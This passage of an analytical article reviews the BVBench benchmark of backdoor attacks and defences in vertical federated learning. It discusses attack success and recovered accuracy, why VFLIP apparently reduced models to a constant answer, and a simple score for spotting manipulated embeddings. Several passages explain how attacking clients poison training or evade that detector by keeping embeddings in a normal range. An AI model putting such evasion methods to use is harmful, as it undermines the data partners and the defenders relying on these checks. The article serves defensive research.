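Zhao and colleagues also varied the number of clients on Satellite from two to sixteen, so that the attacker supplied between half and a sixteenth of the top model's input. Across this range, attacks that put the trigger in the embedding generally did better than those that put it in the raw data. They attribute this to the bottom model, which weakens a raw-data trigger, whereas an embedding trigger reaches the top model directly.

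Embedding attacks did not always outperform raw-data attacks. With 16 clients, VILLAIN scored lower than three of the four raw-data attacks. On PTB-XL, LFBA and Xuan and colleagues' BadVFL beat every embedding attack except BackSplitVFL. A bottom model learns to pass on information that helps the prediction, so on some datasets it may preserve a raw-data trigger quite well.

### Did the defences restore the right answer?

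Because a blocked attack can still leave a wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues also report recovered accuracy, which they call "utility recovery". They run the defended model on manipulated samples, compare its predictions with the true labels and compute

$$\text{recovered accuracy} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{c=1}^{C} F_c, \qquad F_c = \frac{2 P_c R_c}{P_c + R_c}.$$

Here $P_c$ is the share of samples assigned to class $c$ that belong to it, and $R_c$ is the share of samples in class $c$ that the model classifies correctly. Clean accuracy uses the same formula on unmanipulated samples. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants are good risks and the model approves everyone. The model is right 80 per cent of the time, but $F_c$ is 0.89 for "approve" and 0 for "reject", so it scores only 44 per cent.

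A perfect defence would raise recovered accuracy to match clean accuracy. The table shows clean accuracy, attack success rate and recovered accuracy, in that order, as percentages averaged over the nine attacks and all target classes. The last four defences are general techniques. Gradient pruning drops part of the gradients that the server sends back, embedding normalisation puts embeddings on a common scale, and embedding dropout randomly sets parts of them to zero.

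| Defence | Vehicle | NUS-WIDE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 / 74 / 36 | 78 / 83 / 49 |
| VFLIP | 22 / 34 / 21 | 42 / 50 / 42 |
| VFLMonitor | 63 / 29 / 32 | 77 / 60 / 73 |
| UBD | 83 / 72 / 32 | 77 / 72 / 59 |
| GBD | 81 / 38 / 32 | 74 / 72 / 48 |
| Gradient pruning | 85 / 67 / 40 | 79 / 79 / 53 |
| Gradient noise | 83 / 57 / 54 | 76 / 54 / 72 |
| Embedding normalisation | 85 / 74 / 43 | 77 / 54 / 68 |
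| Embedding dropout | 85 / 75 / 42 | 79 / 78 / 55 |

On Vehicle, VFLMonitor stopped most samples from reaching the target class but left the server's predictions slightly less accurate than with no defence. It cut the attack success rate from 73.68 to 29.03 per cent, while recovered accuracy fell from 35.66 to 31.79 per cent. Recovered accuracy was above zero even without a defence because some of the nine attacks barely worked and left many predictions correct.

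On Vehicle, the same is true of all four defences designed for vertical federated learning, whereas all four general techniques raised recovered accuracy. Zhao and colleagues see a clear advantage for the specialised defences, but the advantage is mainly in the attack success rate.

Some defences did better on NUS-WIDE. VFLMonitor and gradient noise both kept clean accuracy within about two points of the undefended model's and brought recovered accuracy above 70 per cent. With gradient noise, the attack's success rate was only 4 points above that of a trigger with no effect. Neither defence did as well on the other datasets. On PTB-XL, gradient noise lowered clean accuracy from 42 to 14 per cent. On KUHAR, VFLMonitor lowered it from 63 to 26 per cent.

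The averages also obscure large differences between attacks. On KUHAR, the average success rate without a defence was 20.48 per cent, but six of the nine attacks scored about the same as, or lower than, a trigger with no effect. A defence that completely stopped BackSplitVFL, the strongest attack there, would lower the average by only about 7 percentage points, so the average is of little use to an insurer facing that one attack.

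### Why VFLIP did so badly

VFLIP has the most extreme results in the benchmark. On KUHAR, it cut the attack success rate from 20.48 to 6.18 per cent, more than any other defence, and clean accuracy from 62.81 to 0.31 per cent. The figures for all five datasets suggest what happened:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Success rate with VFLIP | Trigger with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 63.73% → 18.73% | 30.56% | 25.00% |
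| KUHAR | 62.81% → 0.31% | 6.18% | 5.56% |
| PTB-XL | 41.86% → 5.12% | 24.44% | 20.00% |
| Vehicle | 83.70% → 22.44% | 33.62% | 33.33% |
| NUS-WIDE | 78.08% → 41.94% | 50.00% | 50.00% |

These are roughly the scores of a model that gives every sample the same answer. Its attack success rate is 100 per cent when that answer is the target class and zero otherwise. Nine attacks with four possible targets make 36 combinations on Satellite, and $11/36$ is 30.56 per cent. On PTB-XL there are 45 combinations, and $11/45$ is 24.44 per cent. On NUS-WIDE, recovered accuracy and clean accuracy are both 41.94 per cent, as one would expect if the model ignores its input. Zhao and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it also fits their finding that on Satellite, VFLIP nearly eliminated attacks targeting three classes and strengthened those targeting the largest.

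If this is right, the low attack success rates against VFLIP in BVBench do not show whether it can block a trigger, since a trigger would also fail to change the decisions of a server that approved every applicant.

The vote cannot be the only cause. With two clients, as in KUHAR and Vehicle, the original rule can never remove an embedding. The appendix to BVBench lists the number of clients but does not mention a different rule for VFLIP. Yet Zhao and colleagues report that VFLIP detected attacks well on Vehicle, so they must have changed the rule or measured detection differently. If one vote was enough to remove an embedding, two clients whose embeddings disagreed could remove each other's, leaving none for the autoencoder to use.

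A more general explanation is that the autoencoder did not train properly. VFLIP passes every prediction through the autoencoder, so a poorly trained one ruins the model's predictions whatever the result of the vote. In Cho and colleagues' own tests on NUS-WIDE, with four clients and five classes, VFLIP lowered clean accuracy by less than three points.

Zhao and colleagues keep settings fixed because they think a server cannot tune them for each dataset in practice. The restriction is fair for detection rates, which the server could measure only with examples of the attack. But the insurer has labels and can measure clean accuracy, so it would notice a fall from 63 per cent to almost zero and retrain the autoencoder or switch it off.

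### Effective attacks were easy to spot

Zhao and colleagues tested how conspicuous the altered embeddings are with a very simple score. For each embedding, they take the size $r$ of its largest number, ignoring the sign, and compare it with the same client's training embeddings:

$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2\,(1 - F(r))\big),$$

where $F(r)$ is the share of training embeddings whose largest number is no bigger than $r$. An embedding at or below the median gets a score of 1. One that exceeds 99 per cent of the training embeddings gets 0.02.

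They then calculated how often a randomly chosen manipulated embedding gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The value was close to 1 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time. The server can also calculate the score without knowing the true label, so an insurer could use it to check new applicants. The two versions of the score agreed closely (correlation up to 0.98).

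The insurer would still have to deal with false alarms. If one applicant in 1,000 is fraudulent and the insurer flags the top 1 per cent of scores, it would investigate about ten honest people for every fraud it catches.

An attacker who knows about the score can also evade it. VILLAIN's trigger in the two-number example would pass this check, as it passed the length check, because it shrinks the largest number from 1 to 0.5. The attacks in BVBench stood out partly because hardly any of them try to keep embeddings within a normal range.

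In *Silent Poisoning*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe two versions of an attack designed to be stealthy. In one, the client uses the gradients it receives to make subtle changes to its raw data. In the other, it moves its embeddings towards those typical of the target class. Both versions include a penalty for looking unusual and use a measure of statistical consistency to balance effectiveness against detectability. The researchers report high success rates and say that the attacks remain difficult to detect.

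This directly challenges the pattern in BVBench, where attacks were either effective or inconspicuous, but not both. Zhao and colleagues call it an open question whether future attacks can be both. Their benchmark does not include *Silent Poisoning*, so it has not been tested against their score. The version that imitates the target class should worry a defender more, because the largest number in such an embedding may be ordinary. A defender might still detect the embedding by comparing it with the other clients' embeddings of the same person.

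### What a client can be expected to know

Zhao and colleagues consider all nine attacks infeasible in practice because each needs something a client should not have, such as a labelled example of the target class, the full list of classes or the top model's predictions.

The designers of the attacks give several reasons why a client might know more:

- Liu and colleagues say that, besides the examples partners exchange before training, labelled data may be public or for sale.
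- Qiu and colleagues point out that a client may see the predictions because it acts on them, or because they determine how much it gets paid. They also suggest asking customers. A financial firm could learn someone's credit standing by posing a routine question about their loans at another bank.

The attack designers seem to have the better argument in the insurance case. The wearables firm probably employs some of the insurer's customers, who know their own claims history and so give it a few labelled examples. If the firm sold approvals, it would also hear from buyers whether they got their policies. In other partnerships the task may be secret, for instance if a retailer wants to predict something commercially sensitive and refers to its classes only by number.

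Shen and colleagues agree that clients lack label information, but they designed LFBA to work without it by grouping samples with similar gradients. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless list LFBA among the attacks that need to know the target class. The disagreement may be about what counts as success. A client can use grouping to learn which customers belong together, but not which group the insurer approves.

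Zhao and colleagues outline how a client without such knowledge could attack. The client sorts its samples into groups, gives each group its own trigger, and learns what the triggers do by using them on the running model and watching the responses. It must be able to see something of the outcome, as the insurer's customers could. It must also plant several backdoors at once, and BackSplitVFL's failure on all but the largest class shows how difficult that is.

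This dispute does not explain the low success rates in the benchmark, because Zhao and colleagues gave the attacks the knowledge they require. Some attacks succeeded even less often without it.

There is a similar disagreement about what the defender can access. Zhao and colleagues rule out defences that need embeddings known to be clean, and say that all four specialised defences need them. Chen and colleagues present UBD as practical because it does not need the entire model or dataset. Both can be true, since a server may need very little data and still be unable to get it from a client it distrusts. An auditor could supply a small set of clean embeddings by running the client's bottom model on a few hundred records, if the contract allows it.

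### How realistic is the benchmark itself?

The five datasets are more realistic than photographs cut in half, but none comes from banks, insurers or other companies that trade data. *MARS-VFL* explains that few real datasets are public because of privacy concerns, and *VertiBench* names this shortage as one of the main obstacles to realistic benchmarks.

All the BVBench datasets also have fully matched records. *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (Wu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined how common this is by sampling databases extracted from Wikidata, a public collection of facts, and treating each as a separate organisation. Among pairs that could plausibly work together, only 0.2 per cent had fully matched records and 3.5 per cent had a partial match. In two thirds of pairs, one side had less than half as many columns as the other. Records would match far more often between companies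 that identify customers by phone number, so 0.2 per cent is probably too low for insurance. But an insurer would still have customers who own no wearable device, and BVBench does not show how attacks or defences behave when embeddings are missing.

Wu and colleagues add that very few systems are in real use and that most involve only two parties. KUHAR and Vehicle are therefore the most relevant datasets in their number of clients. Having only two parties also rules out any defence that needs a majority of honest clients.

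The benchmark also leaves out Liu and colleagues' triggerless attack. In one variant of HijackVFL, the client trains honestly and changes its embeddings only at inference, but Zhao and colleagues do not say which variant they ran. On Satellite, HijackVFL lowered clean accuracy from 67 to 54 per cent, which honest training should not do, so they probably used a version that poisons the training data. Their results therefore provide little evidence about clients that attack only at inference.
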